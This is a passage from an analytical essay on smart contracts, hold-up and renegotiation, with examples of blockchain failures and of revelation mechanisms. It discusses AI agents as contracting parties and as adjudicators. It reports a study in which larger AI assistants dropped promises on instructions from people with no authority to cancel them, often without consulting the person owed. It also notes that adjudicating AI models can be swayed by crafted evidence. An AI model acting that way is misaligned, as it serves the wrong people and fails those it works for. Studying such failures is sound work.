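A minority kept the original ledger, on which the attacker still had the ether. This group, Ethereum Classic, declared that it stood by the blockchain's immutability. Agreements recorded before the fork now existed on two ledgers, and their parties had to work out which ledger counted.

The second failure involved wallets, made by the company Parity, that required several owners to approve a payment. To save space, hundreds of these wallets relied on one shared program for their basic functions. Parity had left that program without an owner, and its code allowed anyone to claim ownership and then delete it. On 6 November 2017, a user did both, apparently by accident. The deletion froze about 514,000 ether, worth more than $150 million at the time, in 587 wallets. The ledger still showed who owned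 the money, but nobody could move it. In 2018, developers proposed a change to Ethereum that would restore the shared program. The proposal lost a vote weighted by ether holdings, and the network never adopted it.

MakerDAO's failure wasn't caused by a coding error in the same sense. MakerDAO is a lending system that issues dai, a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar, to borrowers who deposit ether as security. When a borrower's ether became worth less than 150 per cent of the loan, the program auctioned it. The proceeds covered the loan and a penalty, and the borrower got back the rest. The designers assumed that competing bidders would keep auction prices close to the market price.

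On 12 March 2020, during the financial panic at the start of the Covid pandemic, ether lost more than 40 per cent of its value in a day. Ethereum became so congested that many automated bidders couldn't get their bids through to MakerDAO's auctions of borrowers' deposits. A few bidders who did get through offered zero dai and won about $8.3 million worth of ether. Many borrowers lost their entire deposit instead of just enough to cover the loan and the penalty, and MakerDAO was left more than 5 million dai short. The holders of its voting tokens had new tokens created and sold to cover the shortfall, and they lengthened the auctions. In September they voted not to compensate the borrowers.

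A more recent case involved Cetus, a currency exchange on a blockchain called Sui. Users deposited pairs of currencies in a common pool and could later withdraw a proportional share. The program was supposed to reject numbers too large for it to handle, but this check contained an error. On 22 May 2025, an attacker deposited almost nothing, received credit for an enormous deposit and withdrew about $223 million of other users' money.

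The attacker moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, blocked the accounts that held the remaining $162 million or so. A week later, validators and investors holding about 91 per cent of the voting power approved a software change that moved this money without the attacker's signature. Cetus used its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation to help cover the rest.

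### Why some losses were reversed

Coding errors caused the losses at The DAO, Parity and Cetus, and formal proofs could in principle have prevented those losses. For example, Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock could have blocked the repeated withdrawals from The DAO if the contract had contained a clause that no investor could take out more than its share. To protect the Parity wallets, someone would have had to think of a clause against deleting the shared program.

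Proofs would have helped MakerDAO's borrowers much less. The auction program sold the ether to the highest bidder, as its rules required, and the highest bid was zero. Preventing this would have required a minimum price or a rule for congested networks, which the designers would have written only if they had foreseen the problem.

Whether the victims got their money back depended less on the type of error than on who could act and whether they wanted to. The DAO's money and the money in the Parity wallets were both on Ethereum, and the original owners were clear in both cases. But The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, so its failure threatened the whole network, and the four-week delay gave users a deadline to act. Nobody was about to escape with the frozen Parity money, and many users had come to see the first fork as a mistake not to be repeated.

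Sui's validators could act faster because there were only about a hundred of them. They saved most of the money by acting quickly, but they also showed that a group this small could take money out of an account without its owner's signature. MakerDAO's token holders had no power over Ethereum, but they could change their own system. They used this power to cover the system's debts, which protected the value of their tokens, rather than to repay the borrowers.

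No network will rewrite its ledger over 80 in escrow, so if the parties to a small deal want mistakes to be correctable, their contract has to give someone the power to correct them.

### Giving someone the power to step in

One solution is a pause key, a password or set of passwords that lets its holder stop the program while people decide what to do. In the data-feed deal, a pause could stop the program from paying for a feed that has become useless because of a change of database. But if the buyer holds the key, it can wait until the supplier has spent the 60, then freeze the 80 and offer to release it in return for a discount. If the supplier holds the key, it can deliver an empty file and block the buyer's refund.

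Hart uses the term "residual control right" for the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. In the coal mine example, the mine's owner holds this right and can therefore choose to dig high-ash coal. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order the manager to supply low-ash coal instead. But it can also fire the manager and keep any idea he has for digging more efficiently, so he has less reason to look for one. Moving control to one side protects that side's investment but exposes the other side's.

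The parties can reduce this problem by giving the key to someone independent. Suppose the buyer has a one in ten chance of changing its database halfway through the work. If it does, a supplier under a rigid contract still finishes the old feed, which is now worth nothing. The combined expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 60, or 30. With a keyholder who can pause the contract and redirect the work, the supplier can adapt the feed for an extra 10, which the buyer pays. The combined expected gain is then 100 − 60 − 1, or 39.

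The keyholder might side with the buyer and help it force the price down to 50. If the chance of this is *q*, the supplier expects to receive 80 − 30*q*, which covers its cost of 60 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. The supplier can therefore accept the deal despite a fair amount of doubt about the keyholder, although it will probably ask for a higher price. The deal won't work if the buyer controls the keyholder, because the supplier would then expect only 50.

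Control can also pass from one party to another during the contract. In Hart's account of debt, a borrower runs its business as long as it makes its payments, and the lender takes control if the borrower misses one. A smart contract could similarly activate the pause key only after a monitor reports a fault. It could also limit each pause to three days. A short pause gives the keyholder less bargaining power than an unlimited one, but it may end before anyone has solved the problem.

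Developers can also make the code upgradeable. Usually the contract refers to a second program that contains its rules, so an authorised person can replace the rules without moving the money. Parity's wallets also relied on a shared program, but they couldn't switch to another one after it was deleted. An upgrade key would have let the owners repair them. But an upgrade key can also let its holder change "pay 80 on delivery" to "pay 50 on delivery". Many systems announce upgrades several days in advance so that users who object can withdraw their money first. This protects a depositor, but not a supplier that has already done work it can't take back.

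A fallback clause specifies what happens if the main terms stop making sense. *Contracting with Escape Clauses* (2023) describes one type as a safety valve that frees a party from its obligations, for example when they become too expensive to fulfil. The data-feed contract might instead let an arbitrator set new terms if the specification no longer fits the buyer's systems. The arbitrator then has discretion over the price and can make mistakes. Without a fallback clause, a court may have to decide whether a deal still stands, as Singapore's courts did in *Quoine v B2C2* after trading programs exchanged currencies at about 250 times the market rate.

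Some fallback clauses require no judgement. For example, MakerDAO could have had a rule that stopped the auctions whenever transaction fees rose tenfold. Nobody could have applied such a rule with bias, though someone might have driven up the fees to trigger it. But it would have covered only that kind of emergency. To deal with an event nobody has thought of, the parties need either someone who can exercise judgement or a rule broad enough to apply to anything.

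Expiry with a refund is a rule of that broad kind. If nobody has proved delivery by the deadline, the buyer gets its 80 back, whatever went wrong. The Airlock uses the same principle to return the travel agency's fee to the family. The rule prevents money from being frozen permanently, and no outsider has to decide anything. But if the supplier needs access to the buyer's database to finish, the buyer can delay access until the deadline passes and recover its 80, by which time the supplier has lost most of the 60. The buyer can also offer to cooperate in return for a lower price, which is another hold-up. If the money went to the supplier at the deadline instead, the supplier would have a reason to delay.

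Splitting the money at the deadline weakens both temptations without removing them. If the contract pays the supplier 60 at expiry and returns 20 to the buyer, the supplier no longer loses money when the buyer obstructs the work. But a dishonest supplier could do nothing and collect 60. The program could prevent this by releasing the money in stages as the supplier proves its progress, if the stages are easy to verify.

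### Rigid terms, flexible terms and resentment

The dispute with Maskin and Tirole also changed Hart's view of why contracts have gaps. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *An Intellectual Contract Honored* quotes the economist Luigi Zingales as saying that Hart "had the intellectual courage to admit defeat". *The Nobel Prize* (2025), a biographical account, describes the theory Hart then developed with Moore, in which a contract acts as a reference point for what each side is entitled to. If the terms leave room for argument, one side may feel cheated and respond with "shading", performing worse in ways the contract doesn't forbid. Rigid terms prevent such arguments but make it harder to adapt.

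Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this theory in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Participants acted as buyers and sellers, and the seller's costs could be low or high. The buyer chose between a rigid contract with a fixed price and a flexible one with a price range. The parties could trade under the rigid contract only if costs were low. Under the flexible one, they could always trade, and the buyer chose a price within the range after learning the costs. The seller then chose normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller slightly more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it.

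When costs were low, sellers chose low quality about 6 per cent of the time under rigid contracts and about 25 per cent of the time under flexible ones. Sellers were willing to lose a little money to punish a buyer whose price they considered unfair. Standard theory predicts that buyers would always prefer the flexible contract, but they chose the rigid one about half the time.

Parties might even leave gaps on purpose to avoid resentment. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein, 2013) discusses Hart's later work with Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka on this idea. Suppose the data-feed contract gives the supplier an extra 15 if the buyer changes its database. If the buyer changes its security system instead, the supplier may expect 15 for that too, even though the work is much easier. Without the clause, the parties might have agreed on 5 without bad feeling. If this theory is right, making contracts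 easier to draft won't fill every gap, because some clauses make later negotiations harder.

These findings may not apply to AI agents. An agent that maximises profit has no reason to give up money for revenge. In ContractSim, most deliberate breaches seem to have been attempts to make money, and nobody tested whether the agents would accept a loss to punish an unfair price. An agent built on a language model might accept such a loss, since it learned from text written by people who resent unfair treatment. Its principal may also feel cheated and tell it to do the minimum. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with AI agents and varying their instructions.

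If agents don't resent low prices, flexible contracts lose one of their disadvantages, but the risk of hold-up remains. In the experiment, sellers made no investment before the buyer set the price. The supplier of the data feed does invest beforehand, so a flexible price can cost it money even if neither agent has feelings about fairness.

In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, Hart and Moore (2004) suggest a compromise. They treat a contract as a list of permitted outcomes. The parties commit to ruling out everything else and bargain later over the outcomes on the list. A longer list makes it easier to adapt but protects investments less.

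A smart contract could apply this idea to the data feed by holding 90 in escrow and letting the agents agree on any price from 70 to 90 on delivery. If the supplier has extra work, they can agree on a higher price. If the buyer tries to force the price down, the contract keeps it at 70 or above, so the supplier still makes a profit of at least 10. But if an unforeseen event raises the supplier's costs to 95, even the highest permitted price is too low, and the supplier will stop work unless the parties can change the limits.

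## Can the parties be stopped from renegotiating?

If the supplier's costs really have risen to 95, both sides gain by raising the price limit to 97, because the feed is still worth 100 to the buyer. But a supplier whose costs are still 60 could ask for the same increase once the buyer has cancelled its old data source, and the agents' messages might be identical in both cases. Forbidding changes to the contract would prevent this kind of hold-up, but it can also destroy a deal that both sides want to save.

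### Why courts struggle to tell the difference

American courts once refused to enforce an agreed increase in payment if the other side offered nothing beyond what it had already promised to do. The appeals court applied this rule against the fishermen in the Alaska Packers case. According to Holden and Malani, most courts have since abandoned it, because it also blocked honest adjustments and parties could evade it by adding some token extra. Courts now ask whether one side agreed under duress, whether the other acted in good faith, or whether an unexpected change justified the new terms.

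These tests depend on facts that a court may be unable to establish. The legal scholar Debora Threedy later reconstructed the Alaska Packers dispute, and Holden and Malani find support in her research for both sides. The fishermen had learned that nets should not be used for a second season, so they may honestly have expected a poor catch, although the company had bought a new type that could be reused. The company was also less desperate than the appeals court believed, since it shared its losses with other canneries and could buy fish from local tribes. On the other hand, the fishermen may have wanted more money only because they met others in Alaska who earned twice as much. The catch that season was exceptionally large. And if the company was under no pressure, its agreement to the raise is hard to explain.

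A signed log of the wage talks would not have settled the case, because it would have recorded the demand and the acceptance, which nobody disputed, but not what the fishermen believed about the nets.

Proof that circumstances had really changed wouldn't be enough either. The legal economist Steven Shavell argues that a court should compare the rise in price with the rise in cost. If the supplier's costs go up by 10 and it asks for 25 more, it has an honest reason to reopen the deal but is also exploiting the buyer. Courts are not good at this calculation. Christine Jolls suggested that courts let parties ban all later changes in advance, which American courts do not do.

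### Contracts that plan for renegotiation

Economists have looked for contracts that let the parties renegotiate but control how they do it. Holden and Malani apply one of these, which Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey published in 1994, to their example of Apple and Corning. In that example, each firm could make an investment that cost 5, but neither did because each expected to lose half the benefit when they renegotiated the price.

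Under the 1994 design, Corning can always insist on a default trade, in which it sells five-sixths of the order for 23⅓. Apple has the right to make one final offer for the whole order. If Corning invests, making five-sixths of the order costs 8⅓, so it keeps 10 after paying for the investment. If it doesn't invest, production costs 13⅓ and it also keeps 10. Because these profits are equal, a tiny change to the default terms would make investing the better choice.

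Apple then offers a price for the whole order that leaves Corning as well off as it would be under the default trade. Apple keeps the rest of the gain, including the full 8 that its investment adds, so it is willing to spend 5 on that investment. Both firms invest, and the total gain rises from 16 to 20.

The design fails if Apple can make another offer, because Corning would refuse the supposedly final offer and wait for a better one. Once Corning has refused, both firms would rather trade the whole order than five-sixths of it, so neither has any reason to enforce the rule against a second offer.

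### Getting the buyer to report the truth

Maskin's procedure is a revelation mechanism, the economists' term for a procedure that rewards honest reports of facts a court cannot check. Such a mechanism could make the price of the data feed depend on how well the supplier did the work. Suppose careful tailoring costs the supplier 60 and makes the feed worth 100 to the buyer, while careless tailoring costs 10 and makes it worth 40. Both agents can see whether the work was careful, but nothing on the ledger shows it. The contract sets a price of 80 for a feed worth 100 and 20 for a feed worth 40. If the buyer reports honestly, it gains 20 either way, and the supplier earns 20 from careful work and 10 from careless work. But once a good feed exists, the buyer can save 60 by reporting that it is worth only 40.

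It doesn't help much to ask both agents for the value and fine them if they disagree. When each expects the other to say 40, each says 40 to avoid the fine, whatever the truth. John Moore and Rafael Repullo published a procedure in 1988 that removes this second equilibrium by adding more steps. Applied to the feed, a simple version close to Maskin's runs as follows:

1. The buyer reports a value. If it reports 100, it pays 80 and the procedure ends.
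2. If it reports 40, the supplier can accept the price of 20 or challenge the report.
3. After a challenge, the program takes a fine of 50 from the buyer and offers it the feed at 70.
4. If the buyer accepts, the supplier receives the 70 and the buyer's fine. If the buyer refuses, it gets no feed, the supplier pays a fine of 50 as well, and both fines go to an outsider.

The table shows what each side ends up with, leaving out what the supplier has already spent.

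| | Feed worth 100: buyer | Feed worth 100: supplier | Feed worth 40: buyer | Feed worth 40: supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 100 | 20 | 80 | −40 | 80 |
| Buyer reports 40, no challenge | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Challenge, buyer accepts | −20 | 120 | −80 | 120 |
| Challenge, buyer refuses | −50 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

As in Maskin's version, the last step makes honesty more profitable than lying. A buyer that reports 40 for a good feed accepts the offer after a challenge, because losing 20 is better than losing 50. The supplier therefore challenges, and the lie leaves the buyer with a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 20. If the feed is worth 40, the buyer would refuse the offer and the supplier would lose 50, so the supplier does not challenge. Truthful reporting is the only subgame-perfect outcome, and nobody pays a fine.

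Renegotiation undoes this procedure just as it undoes Maskin's. If the agents cancel the fines when the buyer refuses and split the value of the feed equally, each ends up with 50 instead of −50. The buyer then gets more by lying than the 20 it gets by being honest. The supplier gets 50 for work that cost it 60, as in the original hold-up.

Irreversible fines solve only part of this problem. Suppose the agents can't recover the fines but can still bargain over the feed and split its value. The buyer gets 50 by refusing the offer and bargaining, and only 30 by accepting, so it refuses. The supplier gets 50 from the bargaining, which just covers its fine, so it would do better to accept the 20 than to challenge. It therefore won't challenge, and the buyer can lie safely. The contract can't easily prevent this by destroying the feed, because the supplier can keep a copy.

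A lower offer fixes this. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a version in which a coin toss decides who gets the good after a refusal, and Holden and Malani give one in which the parties bargain over it. In the data feed example, refusing would then be worth 50 on average to a buyer with a good feed and 20 to a buyer with a poor one. Any offer between 20 and 50 would lead a lying buyer, whose feed is good, to accept and an honest buyer, whose feed is poor, to refuse. At 35, for example, accepting would leave the lying buyer with 65, which is more than 50, and the honest buyer with 5, which is less than 20. The procedure can therefore work even if the parties bargain over the feed, as long as they can't get the fines back.

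### Fines that no court can stop

Ordinary contracts can include penalties, but courts often refuse to enforce one larger than the loss it covers, especially against consumers and small firms. The penalty should go to an outsider rather than the injured party, because a party with that much protection may invest too much. But the two parties would then both rather share the money between themselves, and either might ask a judge to block the payment.

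Holden and Malani imagine a machine that would prevent renegotiation. A party puts cash into it, and the machine burns the cash if that party breaks the rules or if anyone, including a court, tries to switch it off. They argue that a smart contract does the same thing more cheaply. The program would send the penalty to randomly generated accounts and publish the private keys, so that anyone on the network could take the money. If a court later ordered Corning to compensate Apple for a penalty, the code could increase Apple's penalty by the same amount.

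With fines like these, the parties could commit to a single final offer or to the steps of a revelation mechanism. *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts* (Gans, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of international trade, in which a blockchain can host such mechanisms because it can commit payments.

Parties who know too little to design a mechanism could use the fines to ban renegotiation altogether. Holden and Malani recommend this only if the parties expect hold-up to cost more than inflexibility. In the earlier example, where the buyer had a one in ten chance of changing its database, the ban would be worth having if the supplier expected a hold-up. A rigid contract still had an expected gain of 30, but without the ban the supplier would never start and the gain would be zero.

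Governments could ban such penalties. Holden and Malani think a ban is unlikely to work, since both parties want the penalty when they sign and neither has much reason to report it. They probably worry too little about courts. (The paper discloses that Malani was advising a company that uses blockchain technology.) A judge may be unable to retrieve money from anonymous strangers but can still order one party to compensate the other. The code can raise the penalty in response only if an oracle reports the judgment, and the party that would pay the higher penalty has a strong reason to keep the judgment secret.

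Two other limits matter more for small deals. The parties need enough money to pay the fines, so both agents in the data-feed deal must set aside 50 on top of the price or the cost of the work. Automatic fines also punish honest mistakes. Holden and Malani give the example of an Apple employee who accidentally emails a draft of the final offer, which the contract must treat as final. A buyer's agent that misreads its own usage statistics and reports 40 by mistake would lose 20 instead of gaining 20.

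### When the parties are slightly unsure

Even perfect enforcement would not solve the problem of imperfect information. The argument for honesty assumed that both agents know what the feed is worth, and that each knows the other knows. Aghion and colleagues studied what happens when each side instead receives a signal of its value that is almost always right.

Suppose the supplier estimates from its measurements that the feed is worth 100, but the buyer reports 40. If the supplier believes that buyers report honestly, it will conclude that its measurements are wrong, since the buyer knows its own business better. With the figures in the table, a challenge is worthwhile only if the supplier thinks there is at least a 41 per cent chance that the buyer is lying, so a supplier that trusts the buyer doesn't challenge. The buyer expects this and reports 40 even when it knows the feed is good,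 so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium.

Aghion and colleagues prove that this happens however rare the errors are. The procedure still fails if the parties can randomise their choices, because some lies or missed challenges persist as the errors become rarer. With another pattern of errors, they find an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports the low value and the seller never challenges. More generally, they prove that if a step-by-step procedure implements a pricing rule like this one when information is perfect, some arbitrarily small doubt creates an equilibrium with the wrong outcome.

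A Bank of England working paper, *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), replies that people typically know their own preferences better than anyone else does, and so considers a narrower range of doubts. The restriction is reasonable, but the standard procedure still fails in the example above, where the buyer already knows the value better than the supplier.

AI agents could remove the doubt by relying on a single monitor that signs its readings, but the program could then read the monitor too, and the parties could base the price on those readings without reports or challenges. The procedure is therefore useful only for facts that no shared instrument measures, and two agents are most likely to disagree slightly about those facts. Aghion and colleagues suggest a different remedy, giving the seller a fallback such as ownership of an asset. The supplier could, for example,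 build the feed from parts that it can sell to other customers.

### What people did in the laboratory

*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure on people. A good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the contract set the price at half the value the buyer reported. In the main version, the seller could challenge either report. If the seller did, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and was offered the good at 25 after a low report or 75 after a high one. If the buyer refused the offer, the seller paid 25 and the good was lost.

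When both sides knew the value exactly, the later steps went almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged more than 90 per cent of lies and fewer than 5 per cent of truthful reports. Buyers who had lied accepted the offer more than 90 per cent of the time, and honest buyers always refused it. But buyers with a high-value good still lied more than 30 per cent of the time.

The buyers seem to have feared that sellers would challenge truthful reports. A buyer with a good worth 70 earned 35 from a truthful report that went unchallenged but lost 25 if the seller challenged it. A lie that the seller challenged still earned 20. So a buyer who thought a truthful report had more than a one in four chance of being challenged could expect to earn more by lying, even if the lie was certain to be challenged. Sellers actually challenged fewer than one in twenty truthful reports. Most of the buyers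 who lied expected to earn more by lying, but so did most of those who told the truth. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore came from the participants' preference for telling the truth and not from the fines.

Uncertainty made lies about a high value more common. When participants received signals that were right 90 or 95 per cent of the time, these lies rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fade with experience. Participants lied as often with signals that were right 99 per cent of the time as with signals that were right 95 per cent.

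Aghion and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which the seller could not challenge a high report. Lying fell greatly when information was perfect but remained common when it was imperfect. The data-feed procedure also rules out such challenges, so it avoids the buyers' main fear but not the effect of small doubts.

Anger is another obstacle. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines provoke retaliation even against legitimate challenges. A buyer caught lying can take revenge by refusing the offer, which makes the seller pay a fine too. Revenge was expensive in the 2018 experiment, where a buyer had to give up 45 to cost the seller 75. In the data-feed procedure, a buyer could cost the supplier 170 by giving up only 30. Fehr and colleagues used a theory of such reactions to design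 a new mechanism, which achieved high rates of truth-telling.

Whether AI agents would do better is an open question. An agent can easily work through four steps, and one that maximizes only profit won't give up any of it for revenge. The buyer's agent might also run the supplier's model beforehand to check that it doesn't challenge honest reports. But agents built on different models may misjudge one another, as Llama 4 Maverick did in the diner's dilemma. Researchers could repeat the 2018 experiment with language models, pairing each with copies of itself and with other models.

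Agents may also be able to defeat the procedure in a way that people can't. Suppose the buyer's agent runs on code that the supplier can inspect, and the code refuses every offer made after a challenge. A challenge would then cost the supplier 50, so the supplier accepts the price of 20 for a feed worth 100. The procedure fails because it relies on the buyer choosing its best option after a challenge, and this buyer has already committed to refusing.

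### Agreements outside the ledger

The parties can also leave the recorded agreement unchanged and cancel its effect with a second agreement. Holden and Malani describe how Apple could comply with its original contract but make Corning sign another one for more glass, at a price reduced by the amount Apple would have gained from a hold-up. In the data-feed deal, suppose the program pays the supplier 80 when the buyer confirms delivery. The buyer refuses to confirm unless the supplier also sells it a year's maintenance, normally priced at 40, for 10. The ledger shows that the feed was delivered and paid for in full, but the supplier is no better off than if it had accepted 50 for the feed.

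A side agreement also has to be enforced. After collecting the 80, the supplier could refuse to provide the cheap maintenance, and the buyer could hardly complain to a court. But the smart contract technology that makes the original agreement binding also makes it easier to undo. The agents can write another contract that confirms delivery and transfers 30 back to the buyer in a single step, so neither has to trust the other.

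Holden and Malani suggest an exclusivity clause that penalises any further trade between the two parties. This would also stop honest repeat business, which is often the best reason to keep a promise. A narrower clause could penalise only later deals at a lower price, but then a supplier whose costs fell could not pass on the saving. Holden and Malani also suggest more elaborate contracts that set out a framework for all later trades.

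These clauses work only if the program can detect the side deal. Holden and Malani would give it access to the parties' messages and bank accounts, and expect the parties to agree because both want the penalties when they sign. They concede that some banks don't offer such access and that employees can talk in person. AI agents make detection harder because they can open a new account in seconds and send the 30 to another company in the buyer's group. The agents' own actions are easier to control. An agent confined to a system like Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock can use only the tools listed in its contract, so it can't make a side deal, though its principal can still telephone the supplier.

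Collateral can make up for weak detection, but the amounts are large. If monitoring catches one side deal in ten and the buyer gains 30 from each, the penalty must exceed 300 to deter the buyer, which is more than three times what the feed is worth. Holden and Malani suggest that the parties could borrow against the assets they set aside, or that the program could take out a loan in the name of the party that owes the penalty. Parties without enough assets have to accept smaller penalties and a higher risk of hold-up.

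A smaller deposit might be enough if the contract paid it to anyone who proved that a side deal existed. Proposing one would then be risky for the buyer, because the supplier could submit the signed proposal and collect the deposit. But a careful buyer would avoid this risk by leaving its proposals unsigned.

### Who may change the terms

Most agreements should allow some changes, so an agent has to know who may change or cancel a promise. In October 2026, Wei, Shen and colleagues tested this in a simulated office chat (*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, 2026). An AI assistant promises an employee, say Alice, that it will do something once a condition is met, such as book a room when the agenda is final. Later, someone tells the assistant not to bother. Only Alice, a person she has named, or someone authorised by company policy can release the assistant, and higher rank alone isn't enough.

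Six models played 1,080 test episodes each. The larger ones dropped a promise when almost anybody told them to. With no policy in the prompt, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 per cent of cases after an ordinary colleague directly told it to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83 per cent, mostly without asking Alice. When the instruction came from Alice's manager, the rates were 97 and 100 per cent. Some of these failures had other causes, since the two models also dropped 31 and 17 per cent of promises that nobody had cancelled.

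Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69 per cent of cases after Alice herself had cancelled it. It typically acknowledged the cancellation but failed to take it into account when the condition was later met. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models followed the colleague's instruction in at least 67 per cent of cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 per cent.

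A paragraph of policy explaining who may cancel a request greatly helped the larger models. They began to check with Alice, and the share of episodes that GPT-6.1 Sol handled correctly rose from 50 to 81 per cent. The policy did little for the smaller models that forgot cancellations. Wei and colleagues therefore let five models keep their own ledger of promises and update it after each change. Four then carried out almost no cancelled promises. But without the policy, all five recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, in 42 to 85 per cent of relevant cases. GPT-6 Luna did best with both the policy and the ledger, handling 83 per cent of episodes correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone.

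These were scripted promises to colleagues, not contracts between companies, so the rates may not carry over. But the same mistake could easily happen in the data-feed deal. An engineer at the buyer's company tells the supplier's agent in writing that the feed is no longer needed, the agent stops work and logs the cancellation, and the buyer later demands its feed.

The agreement can reduce this risk by listing the keys that may approve a change on each side and requiring both sides to sign. Each amendment should contain the hash of the version it replaces, and the record should show which duties the parties still owe. The supplier's agent would then ignore the engineer's message or check with someone who holds a listed key.

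Such rules stop unauthorised changes, but they don't stop a hold-up, because a supplier that gives in signs the change with the correct key. The supplier's principal can protect itself by limiting what its agent may accept. Suppose the agent can agree to extra work or a later deadline but needs a manager's approval to take less than 80, and the manager takes a week to answer. A hold-up would gain the buyer at most 30. If a week without the feed would cost the buyer more than that, it does better to pay the 80 now.

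## Who decides when the facts are disputed?

A buyer that can't get a discount by stalling can claim that the feed is faulty. Suppose the contract requires the supplier to fit the feed "to the buyer's systems", and a perfect log holds the signed terms, the supplier's delivery notice and the hash of every file. The buyer's agent writes that a fifth of the customer records in the feed don't match its own, and asks for its 80 back. The supplier's agent answers that the buyer's database is full of duplicates. The log proves that each agent made its statement, and when, but it doesn't settle whose records are wrong or whether a mismatch of this kind breaks the promise.

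Somebody has to settle both points before any money is paid, and their verdict determines the payment even if it is wrong. A supplier that expects bad verdicts has less reason to do good work or to sign the agreement at all.

### How accurate an adjudicator must be

Suppose the supplier can save 30 by tailoring the feed carelessly. An adjudicator examines the delivery and fines the supplier an amount *F* if it finds the work careless. Let *p* be the chance that it fines a careless supplier, and *e* the chance that it wrongly fines a careful one. Carelessness saves the supplier *g*, here 30, but costs it *pF* in expected fines. Careful work also costs it something, *eF*, because the adjudicator makes mistakes. Careful work is at least as profitable when

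(*p* − *e*)*F* ≥ *g*.

For a given fine, deterrence depends only on how much more likely the adjudicator is to fine a careless supplier than a careful one. If it fines nine in ten of both, even a very large fine gives suppliers no reason to take care.

If the adjudicator is right 95 per cent of the time in both directions, *p* − *e* is 0.9 and a fine of about 33 is enough. If it is right 83 per cent of the time, the difference is 0.66 and the fine has to be about 45. A mediocre adjudicator therefore requires a slightly larger deposit, and the careful supplier also has to pay any mistaken fines out of an expected profit of 20.

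| Right in both directions | Fine needed | Careful supplier's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33 | 1.7 |
| 83% | 45 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 75 | 22.5 |
| 58% | 188 | 79 |

At an accuracy of about 71 per cent, the expected loss equals the supplier's whole profit. At lower accuracy, a supplier that intends to work carefully won't sign at a price of 80. The buyer could offer a higher price if it received the fines, but it would then gain from wrong verdicts and have a reason to seek them.

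Checking fewer deliveries doesn't help the careful supplier. If the adjudicator checks one delivery in ten, the fine has to be ten times as large, so the supplier loses the same amount on average, but in rarer, larger fines. With the 83 per cent adjudicator, the supplier would then have to deposit about 455 for a deal worth 80.

These figures are based on random mistakes, but a careless supplier will try to cause them. Suppose it can present its evidence misleadingly enough that the 83 per cent adjudicator catches it only half the time, while careful suppliers still face a 17 per cent chance of a wrongful fine. The necessary fine then doubles to 91. An adjudicator's average accuracy may matter less than how easily a party can sway it.

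### What the choices cost

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a thesis on settling bets with AI, describes several of the oracles now in use. The table's times for bonded challenges and token votes come from UMA, a blockchain service that the thesis covers, and the cost for an AI model comes from a tool that UMA built. The entries for arbitrators and courts are rough orders of magnitude.

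| Who decides | How | Cost and time | How a party might corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or signed data feed | A program reads a measurement | Almost nothing; seconds | Tamper with the thing it measures |
| Bonded challenge | A claim stands unless someone stakes money against it | Little if nobody objects; 2 hours to 2 days | Make a false claim that nobody checks |
| Token-holder vote | Holders vote in proportion to their stake | 2 to 4 further days | Buy tokens or bribe voters |
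| AI model | A model reads the evidence | About half a cent; usually minutes | Write evidence that sways it |
| Arbitrator | A chosen expert hears both sides | Often thousands of dollars; weeks or months | Bribery, or the promise of repeat business |
| Court | A judge applies the law | Often more; months or years | Outspend the other side |

Sensors suit facts that a machine can measure, such as the feed's delay. A signature on a reading proves which device produced it, and services such as Chainlink combine reports from many operators so that one false report changes little. Neither precaution helps if a party manipulates the thing measured. In October 2022, a trader drove up the price of a token on the exchange Mango Markets, then borrowed about $110 million against it. The price reports reflected real trades, which the trader had made to raise the price. According to Kota, attacks on oracles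 cost blockchain lending and trading systems over $400 million in 2022. A data supplier could manipulate the measured delay in a similar way, on a small scale, by recognising the monitor's requests and answering them first.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a bonded challenge for the supplier's stake. The contract accepts the work without examination unless the buyer objects within a set period and posts a bond equal to the stake. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides, and the contract releases or confiscates the money. Most claims should never reach a panel. On UMA, people dispute only about 1.5 per cent of claims.

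The bond is meant to discourage false complaints. Suppose the adjudicator is right 83 per cent of the time and the bond is 45. A buyer that falsely reports a fault then has a 17 per cent chance of recovering its 80, worth about 14 on average, and an 83 per cent chance of losing the bond, an average loss of about 37, so it does better to pay. But a buyer whose feed is useless expects to gain about 59 by objecting.

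Fees also affect whether an honest buyer objects to a faulty feed. Suppose the panel charges 500 and the loser pays. If the panel is right 95 per cent of the time, the buyer expects to recover 76 and lose 27, so it still objects. It doesn't object if the panel is right 83 per cent of the time, because it then expects to recover 66 and lose 93. An expensive panel can therefore protect even a small deal, as long as the panel is accurate and both sides can set aside the 500.

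The time limit also lets a supplier recover its stake before a fault appears. This happens if the buyer has two days to object but the feed breaks down only at the end of each month. Under the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues, the supplier's reputation score would fall when the fault came to light. That deters a supplier that wants more customers under the same name.

### When token holders vote

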